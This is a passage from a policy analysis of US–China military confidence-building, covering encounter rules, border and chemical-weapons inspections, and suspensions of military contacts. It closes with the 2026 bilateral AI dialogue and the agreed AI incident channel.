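
The rules seemed to help at first. Glaser counted at least five unsafe intercepts in 2014 and found they had become less frequent by September 2015. But on September 15, the first of the two signing dates for the aircraft rules, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane.

The number of intercepts then rose sharply. According to an account published by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, the Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. Aquilino said that not all of the 180 were unsafe and unprofessional, but he thought all were "really concerning" (The Washington Times, 2023). He described a fighter that flew 15 feet from an American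 plane's wing for 45 minutes.

Most American reconnaissance flights probably passed without such an incident. Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) reports that a Chinese research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, counted about 1,200 missions by large American reconnaissance planes over the South China Sea in 2025. If the Americans flew about as often in 2021–2023, 180 risky intercepts would be one for every 13 flights. The real proportion was probably lower, because the Pentagon's count of intercepts covers a larger area and other kinds of aircraft.

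Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, blamed the risky flying on a "centralized and concerted campaign" to make the United States change its operations, rather than on reckless pilots. If he was right, the crews were taking risks because their commanders wanted them to. Better rules would not have helped much, because they are meant to prevent accidents between crews who want to avoid them. In late October 2023, just after the Pentagon's announcement, a Chinese pilot closed on an American plane at what Indo-Pacific Command called "uncontrolled excessive speed", which is almost exactly what the 2015 supplement advises against.

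Risky intercepts then dropped off within two months, according to KTVZ's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*. Xi met President Biden in California that November. By April 2024, American officials had seen less unsafe behavior for several months, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. In December 2024, the U.S. Department of War confirmed that the PLA had reduced risky intercepts since late 2023.

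American forces don't seem to have caused this improvement by staying away, because Aquilino said in December 2023 that his operations to assert freedom of navigation had been "consistent". The same rules were in force when intercepts increased and when they fell, so the most likely explanation for both is a decision by Chinese leaders. American crews had reported the close passes, and the Pentagon had published some of their videos, but as Glaser told MarineLink, there is "no consequence" for an operator who ignores the rules.

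American officials have since described the trend without giving a comparable new count. In April 2026 General Adams, of US defense intelligence, said that the PLA was still acting unsafely at sea and in the air, according to The Washington Times (2026). He gave two examples, both involving American allies: a Chinese ship had aimed a laser at a German plane over the Gulf of Aden, and Chinese forces had released flares close to an Australian patrol plane. Two examples can't prove much, but they would be consistent with the PLA having become more careful with Americans than with their allies, since the memorandum covers only American and Chinese forces.

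### China's objection to making encounters safer

Chinese officials say the real danger comes from American forces operating so close to China. When a reporter asked about the drop in intercepts in December 2023, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin replied that China "always firmly opposes" frequent American close reconnaissance. In June of that year, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, told a conference in Singapore that countries could best avoid incidents by keeping their ships and planes away from other countries' territory.

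On this view, safety rules partly work against China's aim of reducing American surveillance. An American commander who expects dangerous intercepts might send fewer flights or keep them farther from China. If both sides follow the rules, the flights become safer and the commander has less reason to limit them. The rules may also make close surveillance look like a normal activity that China has accepted.

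The United States replies that its forces don't need China's acceptance. Under the law of the sea, a country's territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from its coast. The United States holds that military ships and planes may operate freely beyond that limit. The 2001 collision happened more than 75 miles from Hainan Island, and the 2014 intercept about 135 miles away. China has claimed more control, and has in the past demanded that American forces ask permission before surveillance flights or freedom-of-navigation operations in contested waters, according to The Washington Times (2024).

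The memoranda do not resolve this disagreement. The preamble to the rules only recognizes that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and that the United States observes customary law as reflected in the convention. China did not consent to American surveillance by signing the memoranda, and its officials have continued to object to it.

The Chinese are right, though, that the rules benefit the United States more. The rules reduce the danger to American crews without requiring them to fly elsewhere, and the estimate of 1,200 missions in 2025 suggests that surveillance is still frequent. A Chinese strategist who believes that risky intercepts might eventually drive the Americans away would be giving up a method of pressure by following the rules.

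The objection gets weaker as Chinese forces travel farther from home. In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers flew together for the first time into the zone off Alaska where the United States asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. On such flights Chinese crews may be the ones intercepted. In 1998 the PLA mostly met American forces near its own coast and had little need for rules to protect its crews elsewhere. Operating farther from home may be one reason it later became more willing to accept such rules. In 2018 it supported voluntary guidelines for encounters between military aircraft across the region, as BloombergQuint's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes* reported.

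### The maritime talks in 2026

The annual talks under the 1998 agreement now review how well both sides have followed the rules. They resumed in April 2024 after a break. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up further channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025).

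A working group met in Hawaii on May 28 and 29, 2026. According to a PLA statement reported by CGTN (2026), the two sides evaluated how they had carried out the rules since their 2025 meeting and agreed that good communication can help frontline troops act more professionally.

In October China accused an American warship of illegally entering waters near Sabina Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea (The Jerusalem Post, *China confronts US warship near Sabina Shoal as Taiwan tensions escalate*). No American combat ship had entered the disputed waters there for more than a year, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). The Chinese navy followed and monitored the ship. The rules allow this because they govern how a ship follows another, not whether it may. After such a long gap, good behavior at sea in 2025 and 2026 would be weaker evidence that the rules work than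 it was in late 2023, when American operations were continuing as before.

The next meeting took place in Shanghai about a month later, from November 18 to 20, and combined the year's second working group with the annual session. The two militaries reviewed how they had carried out the rules that year and discussed ways to improve safety, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They also began to plan the 2027 working group. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the second day of the talks, which the PLA presented as a way to carry out what the two presidents had agreed.

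Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, as saying the two sides needed to refine their rules regularly. Neither Chinese announcement mentioned a new rule, the number of incidents or any breach. The officers may have discussed all of these in private, where they might be franker. But outsiders have to judge compliance from what each government chooses to publish about the other's pilots.

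### Which rules China accepts

China is selective about the rules it accepts. It has accepted agreements that are voluntary, contain broad exceptions and don't affect its weapons or territorial claims. It has been less willing to accept rules that would restrict it more. In 2015 Obama and Xi committed their governments to developing norms for coast guards, which could have been modeled on the naval rules, but six years later none existed. The United States may share the blame, but coast guard rules would have restricted China more than the naval ones did. The Pentagon reports that in 2024 China's coast guard was willing to use violent tactics against the Philippines and Vietnam to assert China's claims.

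Signing the rules for encounters required little of China, but following them has limited what its military does. After October 2023 the PLA largely stopped using risky intercepts to put pressure on the Americans, who were still flying near China's coast and sailing through waters it claims. The rules did not force the PLA to stop, but they gave both militaries a common description of safe behavior.

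The United States has also been careful about what it gives up. It wanted rules that would protect its crews, but it has not offered to fly fewer missions in return. China's demand that American forces ask permission would also be a kind of encounter rule. Washington rejects it because accepting would mean giving up something important to its security, which is similar to the reason Beijing gives for refusing to disclose its warheads.

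## Inspections that China has accepted

China accepts intrusive inspections in some cases. Officers from Russia and Central Asia inspect Chinese military units near their shared borders every year, and international inspectors have visited Chinese industrial sites more than 500 times to check for chemical weapons work. Under both arrangements, China provides figures and lets foreigners check them. The PLA never let American delegations do this when they visited its bases.

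### The border agreements of 1996 and 1997

China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969. Twenty years later they began talks on reducing their forces there, and after the Soviet Union broke up, China continued the talks with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. The five countries' presidents signed an agreement on confidence-building in Shanghai in April 1996 and another on force reductions in Moscow a year later. The four former Soviet states act as one side, called the "Joint Party".

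The 1996 agreement appears in full in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996). It covers a zone 100 kilometers deep on each side of the border. By December 15 each year, each side must give the other its January 1 figures for troops and for each main type of weapon in the zone. The figures cover ground forces, air forces, air-defense aviation and border troops. Neither side may publish them or pass them to anyone else without consent, even after the agreement ends.

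This is transparency about capabilities, which China usually resists. In 2008, its white paper left out the PLA's total size, but the agreement still required China to give its neighbors exact figures for the troops near them. China was evidently more willing to share such figures privately with a neighbor that gave the same data in return than to publish them.

The agreement also limits exercises in the zone to 40,000 people on the long eastern stretch of the Russian–Chinese border, and to 4,000 people or 50 tanks elsewhere. Each side must invite observers to any exercise of 35,000 people or more, so this duty can arise only in the east, for exercises of 35,000 to 40,000 people. Invitations to exercises of 25,000 or more depend on reciprocity.

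If one side doubts that the other is complying, it can demand an answer within seven days, or two in an emergency. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can ask for a further explanation or propose a meeting. But the suspected side decides whether to let anyone visit the site, and on what terms. Under the 1996 agreement alone, China could have limited its neighbors to visits that it controlled as host.

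### Ceilings and compulsory inspections

The 1997 agreement gave the visitors much more power. The Kazakh legal site zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan* carries a poor machine translation, in which the figures are clearer than the wording. Each side may keep up to 130,400 ground, air and air-defense personnel in the zone, plus these weapons:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each side |
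|---|---|
| Tanks | 3,900 |
| Armored vehicles | 5,890 |
| Artillery of 122 mm or more | 4,540 |
| Launchers for missiles with ranges up to 500 km | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 |

These equal ceilings probably constrained Russia more, because much of the Trans-Siberian Railway and several of the Russian Far East's main cities lie close to the border, while China has more room to keep its troops farther back. FAS reported that Russia was to cut its forces in the zone by 15 percent. But the agreement seems to exempt forces in special areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok from on-site inspection, and it names no such areas in China.

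An ordinary inspection works roughly like this:

1. The inspecting side gives at least ten days' notice and names the first site it wants to see, from a list of units and depots that the host has declared.
2. The host replies within three days. It can refuse only because of events beyond its control.
3. At the site, the host provides a diagram and a briefing, and explains any difference between the forces now present and the figures it last reported.
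4. The inspectors, up to seven of them, have up to 24 hours. They may bring cameras, binoculars and tape measures. They may look wherever the host could keep weapons that the agreement limits, but not in rooms with doorways less than two meters wide, which a tank could not get through.
5. The host may cover equipment or close off "sensitive points", as few as possible, but must declare any limited weapons there.
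6. The heads of both teams sign a report.

After the reduction period, each side may inspect the other twice a year in the eastern sector and twice in the western sector. That makes eight inspections a year, the number given in China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026).

In ten days, the host can still tidy a base or coach its officers, but moving a brigade's tanks out of the zone would be risky because Russian satellites might detect it. The host also can't keep sending visitors to the same showcase division, as the PLA did with Americans.

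### The inspections of 2026

In the first round of 2026, a team of nine led by a Russian lieutenant colonel spent three days inspecting a patrol-boat unit of a PLA border brigade, according to the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily (2026). The team heard a briefing on the unit's location, layout and personnel, then looked at equipment stores and barracks. Nine Chinese inspectors went to Birobidzhan, in the Russian Far East, to check an air-defense missile brigade. The team sizes and the three-day stay exceed the limits in the 1997 text. The two sides may have changed the rules since, or the newspaper may have included interpreters in the team sizes and travel in the three days.

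In the last round, in September, the foreign team saw the offices, storerooms and barracks of a local military command in Jixi. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that the Chinese team inspected Russia's 338th missile artillery brigade.

In both rounds, the Chinese inspected a combat brigade while their counterparts saw boats or a local headquarters. American officers have complained of a similar imbalance in their exchanges with China. The explanation may be different here, because the inspectors pick the site. China may have few combat brigades that close to the border, or the Russians may not have cared much which unit they saw.

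Official accounts of these inspections are all favorable. In June the Chinese team confirmed that Russia had fully met its obligations, according to the Russian agency Tass, cited in *Chinese military team inspects Russia bases as Putin hails 'natural allies'* (Shi, 2026). A year earlier, the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said troop levels remained below the limits (*China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*, CentralasianLIGHT, 2025). The teams also tour border cities and hold sports and cultural events together.

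The inspections may have become partly ceremonial, since they have gone on for nearly 30 years and the governments are on good terms. Because the data are secret, outsiders can't tell whether any inspector has ever found a discrepancy. Still, the right to inspect would matter more if relations got worse, and a side would have to give notice to end it.

### China under the Chemical Weapons Convention

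China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare factories that make or use chemicals suitable for such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects sites to check the declarations.

China's declarations cover military sites as well as commercial factories. The convention allows a government to make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to research protection against them. China declares a small facility and a laboratory that do this work at its Chemical Defense Institute, a military research body. It also reports each year on its program for defending against chemical weapons.

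The Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 260 inspections by June 2011. By the end of 2016 China's count had reached 467, including 39 that year. In July 2025 the Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025) counted more than 500 industry inspections alone. According to an official Chinese text that China Daily published that November, China had more declared industrial facilities and had received more inspections than any other member.

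These totals show that China has carried out a demanding treaty across the world's largest chemical industry, but not that it volunteered for extra scrutiny. The OPCW decides which plants to visit. For the two lowest-risk categories of plant, the convention allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, and China received exactly 20 in 2016.

China has also delayed inspections. Industry inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by July 2022 the OPCW's director-general was criticizing China for not resuming them. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2022) replied that this "blame" was inconsistent with the facts and asked the organization to respect China's pandemic rules. China had received 75 industry inspections since 2018, according to a Chinese paper circulated by the OPCW (2023), fewer than it would have received in three years at the 2016 rate. Inspections evidently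 resumed later, since the total had passed 500 by 2025. But the episode shows that a government can delay inspections under a binding treaty by citing its own domestic rules.

### How inspectors get into a sensitive site

The convention's most intrusive provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask for an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate the details under a procedure called *managed access*.

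The two sides first settle the boundary of the area to be inspected. The accuser proposes one, and the host may propose another, which is normally wider. If they can't agree within 72 hours, the host's boundary stands. The host must let the inspectors inside it within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains a banned or controlled substance, so that inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. It may also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the room contains no violation.

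This largely answers the Chinese objection that openness exposes a country's secrets, because the inspectors have one question to answer and the host can hide anything irrelevant to it. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so we don't know whether China would let a team into a PLA base on these terms.

### Japan's abandoned weapons

China had its own reason to want inspectors. Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires Japan to pay for destroying them. Of the 467 inspections China had received by the end of 2016, 107 concerned these weapons.

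The inspectors' presence during this work helps China because it creates an international record of what Japan left behind and how much remains, and the secrets at stake are mostly Japan's. The inspection totals are therefore a better measure of Chinese openness without these visits, which leaves about 360 inspections by the end of 2016. China's chemical companies also stood to gain from membership, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join.

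### Conditions under which China has accepted inspection

The border agreements and the convention share several features that most of the visits sought by Washington lacked.

| Condition | Border agreements | Chemical Weapons Convention | American visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal obligations | Same ceilings and number of inspections for each side | Same rules for all members | None; the sides disputed what was fair |
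| Inspector | Russian and Central Asian officers | International staff | American officers and officials |
| Procedure | Fixed by treaty; inspectors choose sites | Fixed by treaty; OPCW chooses sites | Negotiated each time; host chooses |
| Gain for China | Fewer Russian forces nearby | Japanese cleanup, chemical trade | Goodwill, sometimes a return visit |
| Exposure of nuclear force | Very little | Very little | Some requests aimed at it |

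What China gets in return may matter most. China reported its tank numbers to Russia under an agreement that also limited Russian tanks. If it gave the same numbers to an American delegation, it could expect a return tour at best, because the Pentagon never offered to limit its own forces in exchange.

A fixed procedure also protects the people who have to answer questions. RAND heard that Chinese officers talked more freely once their superiors had approved a subject, and a treaty gives that approval in advance. A fixed procedure also makes a refusal easier to recognize. China broke no rule when it would not show Rumsfeld its Western Hills command center in 2005, but refusing to open a listed border unit would normally be a violation.

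### Whether the cases only show what China doesn't mind revealing

One objection is that neither arrangement covers what China guards most closely. The yearly border data leave out the navy and the missile force. The ceilings count only short-range missile launchers, and both the coast facing Taiwan and the new silo fields are far outside the zone. The chemical convention covers weapons that China says it doesn't have. On this view, China accepts inspectors where it has little to hide, and equal obligations and fixed procedures just make its acceptance look principled.

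This is right about nuclear weapons, since neither case shows that China would open a missile base. It is less convincing about conventional forces. When the border talks began in 1989, the Soviet Union was much stronger than China and had recently been its enemy. The usual Chinese argument implies that the weaker party should refuse to disclose its forces, yet China agreed to disclose its tanks and aircraft in return for limits that also bound its stronger neighbor. Russia seems to have kept inspectors away from two of its most sensitive areas, so China is not alone in protecting such places.

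Both cases met all the conditions and posed little risk to China's nuclear force, so we can't tell from them which condition matters most. Good relations with Russia may also have helped, but they can't explain why China accepted inspectors from the OPCW, whose members include the United States and Japan.

A case that met only some of these conditions, such as an equal treaty with fixed inspections that did cover nuclear weapons, would be better evidence. China has asked for something like the border bargain on nuclear weapons, with the side that has more weapons making the larger cuts. The United States has not agreed to those cuts, so nobody knows whether China would admit inspectors to its missile bases in return.

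## Suspending military contacts as a political tool

China's border inspections with Russia and Central Asia take place under a treaty that a party can leave only after giving notice. Most US–China military contacts have no such protection. Either government can cancel a visit or a round of talks at any time, and both have done so, often in protest at something unrelated.

### A reward or a safeguard

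Chinese officials tend to treat military contact as depending on good political relations. In October 2026 China's defense ministry said that diplomacy between the two presidents sets the course for relations between the militaries. On this view, it makes little sense for generals to keep exchanging visits while the United States sells weapons to Taiwan, and doing so might even suggest that China doesn't much mind the sales.

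American officials usually argue that contact matters most when relations are bad, because a misread maneuver is most likely to start a fight then. According to Kan, General Pace said in China in March 2007 that his main concern was "miscalculation and misunderstanding based on misinformation". When China stopped exchanges over arms sales, the Pentagon complained of "continued politicization".

Some Chinese commentators distrust this argument. The Global Times editorial *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026) complained that "crisis management" has at times meant that Washington keeps testing China's red lines while asking Beijing for restraint. A working telephone line, like rules for safer encounters, may make American commanders more willing to operate near China. But cutting the line would also make an accident harder to contain, which would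 hurt China too.

American governments haven't always followed their own argument either. The two longest breaks in contact, after 1989 and 2001, were largely American decisions.

### The main breaks

| Start | Trigger | Who suspended | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Killing of demonstrators in Beijing | United States | Military contacts and arms sales | Secret White House diplomacy | Contacts until autumn 1993; the arms ban remains |
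| May 1999 | Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | China | High-level military visits; arms control and human rights talks | Trade talks, after a pause | About eight months |
| April 2001 | Aircraft collision | United States | Ship and aircraft visits, social contacts, many exchanges | Contacts that the Pentagon approved one by one | Regular defense talks resumed in late 2002 |
| November 2007 | Disputed | China | Port calls at Hong Kong | Defense talks, work on a hotline | Until early 2008 |
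| October 2008 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China | Some senior visits and other exchanges | High-level economic talks | About five months |
| January 2010 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China | Senior visits and defense talks | An American carrier's visit to Hong Kong | Until late 2010 |
| September 2011 | Arms sale to Taiwan | China | A few exchanges | Annual defense talks that December | A few months |
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China | Talks between theater commanders, policy talks, maritime safety talks | A meeting of defense ministers that November | About 15 months |
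| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China | Nuclear arms control talks | Military policy talks, notice of a missile test | The presidents agreed to a new dialogue in November 2026 |

Few of these breaks were complete. Even in 2022, when China canceled three sets of military talks, its defense minister met his American counterpart three months later. China has mostly stopped the contacts Americans ask for, while keeping enough others to restart the relationship when it wants to.

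Suspending contacts can fail to send a clear message, as it did in 2007. Just after agreeing to the defense hotline, China refused to let American minesweepers in distress into Hong Kong. It also turned away the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had planned to spend Thanksgiving there with their families. The White House said that China's foreign minister had called turning the carrier away a misunderstanding, but the Chinese foreign ministry denied this. Most observers blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and an award Congress had given the Dalai Lama, but the Americans had to guess which of these China was protesting.

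### The aircraft collision of 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3, a slow propeller plane that collects electronic signals. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan Island, where the PLA held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

According to Kan, the PLA had begun aggressively intercepting American reconnaissance flights the previous December. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, nonetheless demanded an apology and compensation. The crew went home after Joseph Prueher, by then the US ambassador in Beijing, signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the plane's landing without verbal clearance.

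When he led Pacific Command, Prueher had promoted exchanges with the PLA and met many of its leaders. American officials still had trouble getting anyone in China to take their calls in the first hours of the crisis. This fits poorly with Admiral Mullen's argument that such relationships help in a crisis. The Chinese officers may not have had permission to talk.

Before the collision, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld was already reviewing whether the exchanges gave the United States enough reciprocity and transparency. A Pentagon memo of April 30 then suspended contacts with the PLA, but the White House objected. Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts case by case, and ruled out social events and visits to China by American ships and aircraft because "it really wasn't business as usual". China didn't let the Americans take the EP-3 home until July 3.

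So the White House would not break off contact completely even while China was still holding the plane. But the restrictions lasted. Although the two sides resumed their regular Defense Consultative Talks in late 2002, the head of Pacific Command still called military contacts "exceedingly limited" in September 2005. The PLA had long wanted Rumsfeld to visit China, as a sign that he had fully restored the relationship, and he went that October.

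### The nuclear talks of 2023 and 2024

American and Chinese diplomats discussed nuclear arms control in Washington on November 6, 2023, shortly before President Biden met Xi in California. The American side wanted China to say more about its nuclear buildup and suggested practical steps to reduce risks. The State Department later complained that China had given no substantive response. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it was holding off on another round of talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

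The United States lost little it already had, because the only round of talks had produced no agreement. China may also have wanted a reason to stop the talks. It has long resisted discussing its warhead numbers, and it could defend a protest about Taiwan in public more easily than a refusal to talk about nuclear risks. But China had agreed to the first round while the United States was already selling arms to Taiwan, so it evidently thought the talks were worth trying.

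The halt was also narrow. On September 14 and 15, 2024, a Pentagon official met the deputy director of the PLA's cooperation office in Beijing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). China also notified the United States of its missile test later that month. It was therefore still willing to share some nuclear information, though not to hold talks on the subject.

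### Leverage or protest

Some Americans have worried that their officials give the PLA leverage by valuing military contact so highly. A defense secretary who says that talks prevent war has to worry when China cancels them, and China can later offer to resume them as if that were a concession.

The break of 2022 to 2023 partly supports this view. China refused a meeting between the two defense ministers in Singapore in June 2023, citing American sanctions on its minister, Li Shangfu. Biden then made it one of his aims for the November summit to restore military talks, which the two countries had held routinely before Pelosi's trip. A U.S. Department of War article later reported that he had "secured" China's agreement.

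But the United States did not grant China's request to lift the sanctions on Li, which it had imposed in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China removed Li from his post in October 2023 and resumed the talks anyway.

Suspensions also failed to stop arms sales to Taiwan. China broke off exchanges over the October 2008 sale, but the United States announced more sales in January 2010 and September 2011. The 2011 sale offered upgrades to Taiwan's older F-16 fighters but left out the 66 new ones it wanted. Fear of China's reaction may have influenced that choice, though China could have reacted in many ways besides canceling visits. In any case, the United States approved the new fighters in 2019.

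The timing of the 2010 break also suggests that China was protesting more than bargaining. It resumed contacts before Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington in January 2011, without any American promise to stop arming Taiwan. If China had been bargaining for a change in policy, it would probably have waited longer or got something in return. A protest can still help a government by showing officers and the public at home that their leaders have responded, and it does much less damage than sanctions or a military confrontation.

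It is hard to judge suspensions by what the United States did next, because nobody can count the arms sales and visits that American officials decided against. After Pelosi's trip, for example, the next speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei. China's large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 probably influenced that choice more than the canceled talks did.

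American suspensions don't seem to have produced much more leverage. The 1989 break didn't change how the party governed China. Between 2001 and 2005 the PLA wanted Rumsfeld to visit, and China opened its missile headquarters to him when he finally did. But China was also preparing for a presidential summit, so it may not have been rewarding him for ending the restrictions.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

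The contacts that resumed after the 2023 summit were fragile. In November 2024 China's new defense minister, Admiral Dong Jun, declined to meet Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first such breakdown in a year.

Hegseth and Dong held their first video call on September 9, 2025. According to the American account of the call, quoted in Morris and Gao (2025), the United States was not seeking conflict with China, nor "regime change or strangulation". Two weeks later, Dong met the first House of Representatives delegation to visit Beijing in six years (Reuters, *US lawmakers hold rare talks with Chinese defence minister*, 2025).

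Hegseth went to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026. He was the first American defense secretary to visit China in nearly eight years, and the first to accompany a president there on a state visit since the two countries normalized relations in the 1970s. But he was seen with Dong only briefly, at a banquet, according to the South China Morning Post's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way for Hegseth’s China* (2026). The Pentagon was planning to send Elbridge Colby, its top policy official, to arrange a separate visit by Hegseth. One of the newspaper's sources thought such meetings would also help the Pentagon work out who was in charge of the PLA after Xi's purges.

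China held up Colby's trip, signaling that it could not approve the visit until Trump decided what to do about a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official’s Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. Trump had already said he was holding the package "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Trump should not give China a veto over such sales.

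This is the best recent evidence for the leverage view, since China was holding up Colby's visit while Trump was delaying the weapons package. But Trump put the package on hold while talking to Xi, before the delay to the visit became public, and he has more important things to bargain for with China than a Pentagon official's trip. China probably saw the visit as one more way to press a president who already seemed willing to delay the weapons.

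Other contacts continued despite the delay. Colby met a senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, at the Pentagon on July 23. The following week Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years", as Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes.

Talks between theater commanders, which China canceled in 2022, have also resumed. At a conference in Canada from August 31 to September 2, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of U.S. Pacific Command (formerly Indo-Pacific Command), met General Yang Zhibin of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command in person for the first time (U.S. Pacific Command's *Readout of Adm. Samuel J. Paparo’s Meetings on the Sidelines* (2026)). The meeting matters more than most because these two commands would probably fight each other in a war over Taiwan.

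People on both sides credit their own country's toughness for the improvement. Paul Buchanan, an American analyst whom Robson quotes, said that "power respects power" and that Trump's trade measures had made room for military cooperation. The Global Times editorial said China's growing strength had made Washington interested in talking. Neither claim is easy to test, but military contacts have revived alongside meetings between the presidents, as one would expect from China's view of such contacts. During his state visit to the United States in September, Xi said the two militaries should hold regular dialogue and improve crisis communication.

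A US–China working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, led by Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's cooperation office. According to Newsroom America, they discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly. Neither government announced a new channel or promised to keep the existing ones open if relations got worse. Such a promise would be the clearest sign that China had accepted the American view of what contact is for. The annual maritime safety talks followed in Shanghai later that month.

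Hegseth's separate visit was still only a prospect. On November 6 Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, said that Hegseth and Paparo might go to China soon. Paparo's visit would be the first by a US Pacific commander since 2015, Sputnik reported, citing the South China Morning Post. When a reporter asked about this a week later, a Chinese defense spokesperson said only that the two defense establishments were coordinating "dialogues at different levels" (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)). By early December there was no public sign that Hegseth's visit had taken place.

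## What the United States and China have agreed and discussed on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up an *incident channel*, a line for warning each other quickly of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in negotiations with He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's trade talks. The AI talks have therefore developed alongside the trade talks and separately from the military contacts that revived that year.

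### The talks from May to September 2026

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Also in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his policy depend on the other's.

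Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up a program to help selected organizations protect their systems, but included no Chinese institutions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

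After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful AI models away from nonstate actors. On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Bessent also said he did not think there would be talks if China were leading in AI. He said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. These remarks would not have reassured a Chinese official who already believed that openness serves the stronger side.

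By mid-September Bessent spoke more modestly of discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026)). The two sides discussed AI in New York that weekend, alongside their trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The United States proposed a system there for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

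Less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

### How the two governments described their agreement

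The two governments announced the agreement in very similar terms at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose for the dialogue, puts the next round in November and mentions the same channel.

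The two texts differ most visibly in their name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Neither text defines what counts as an incident.

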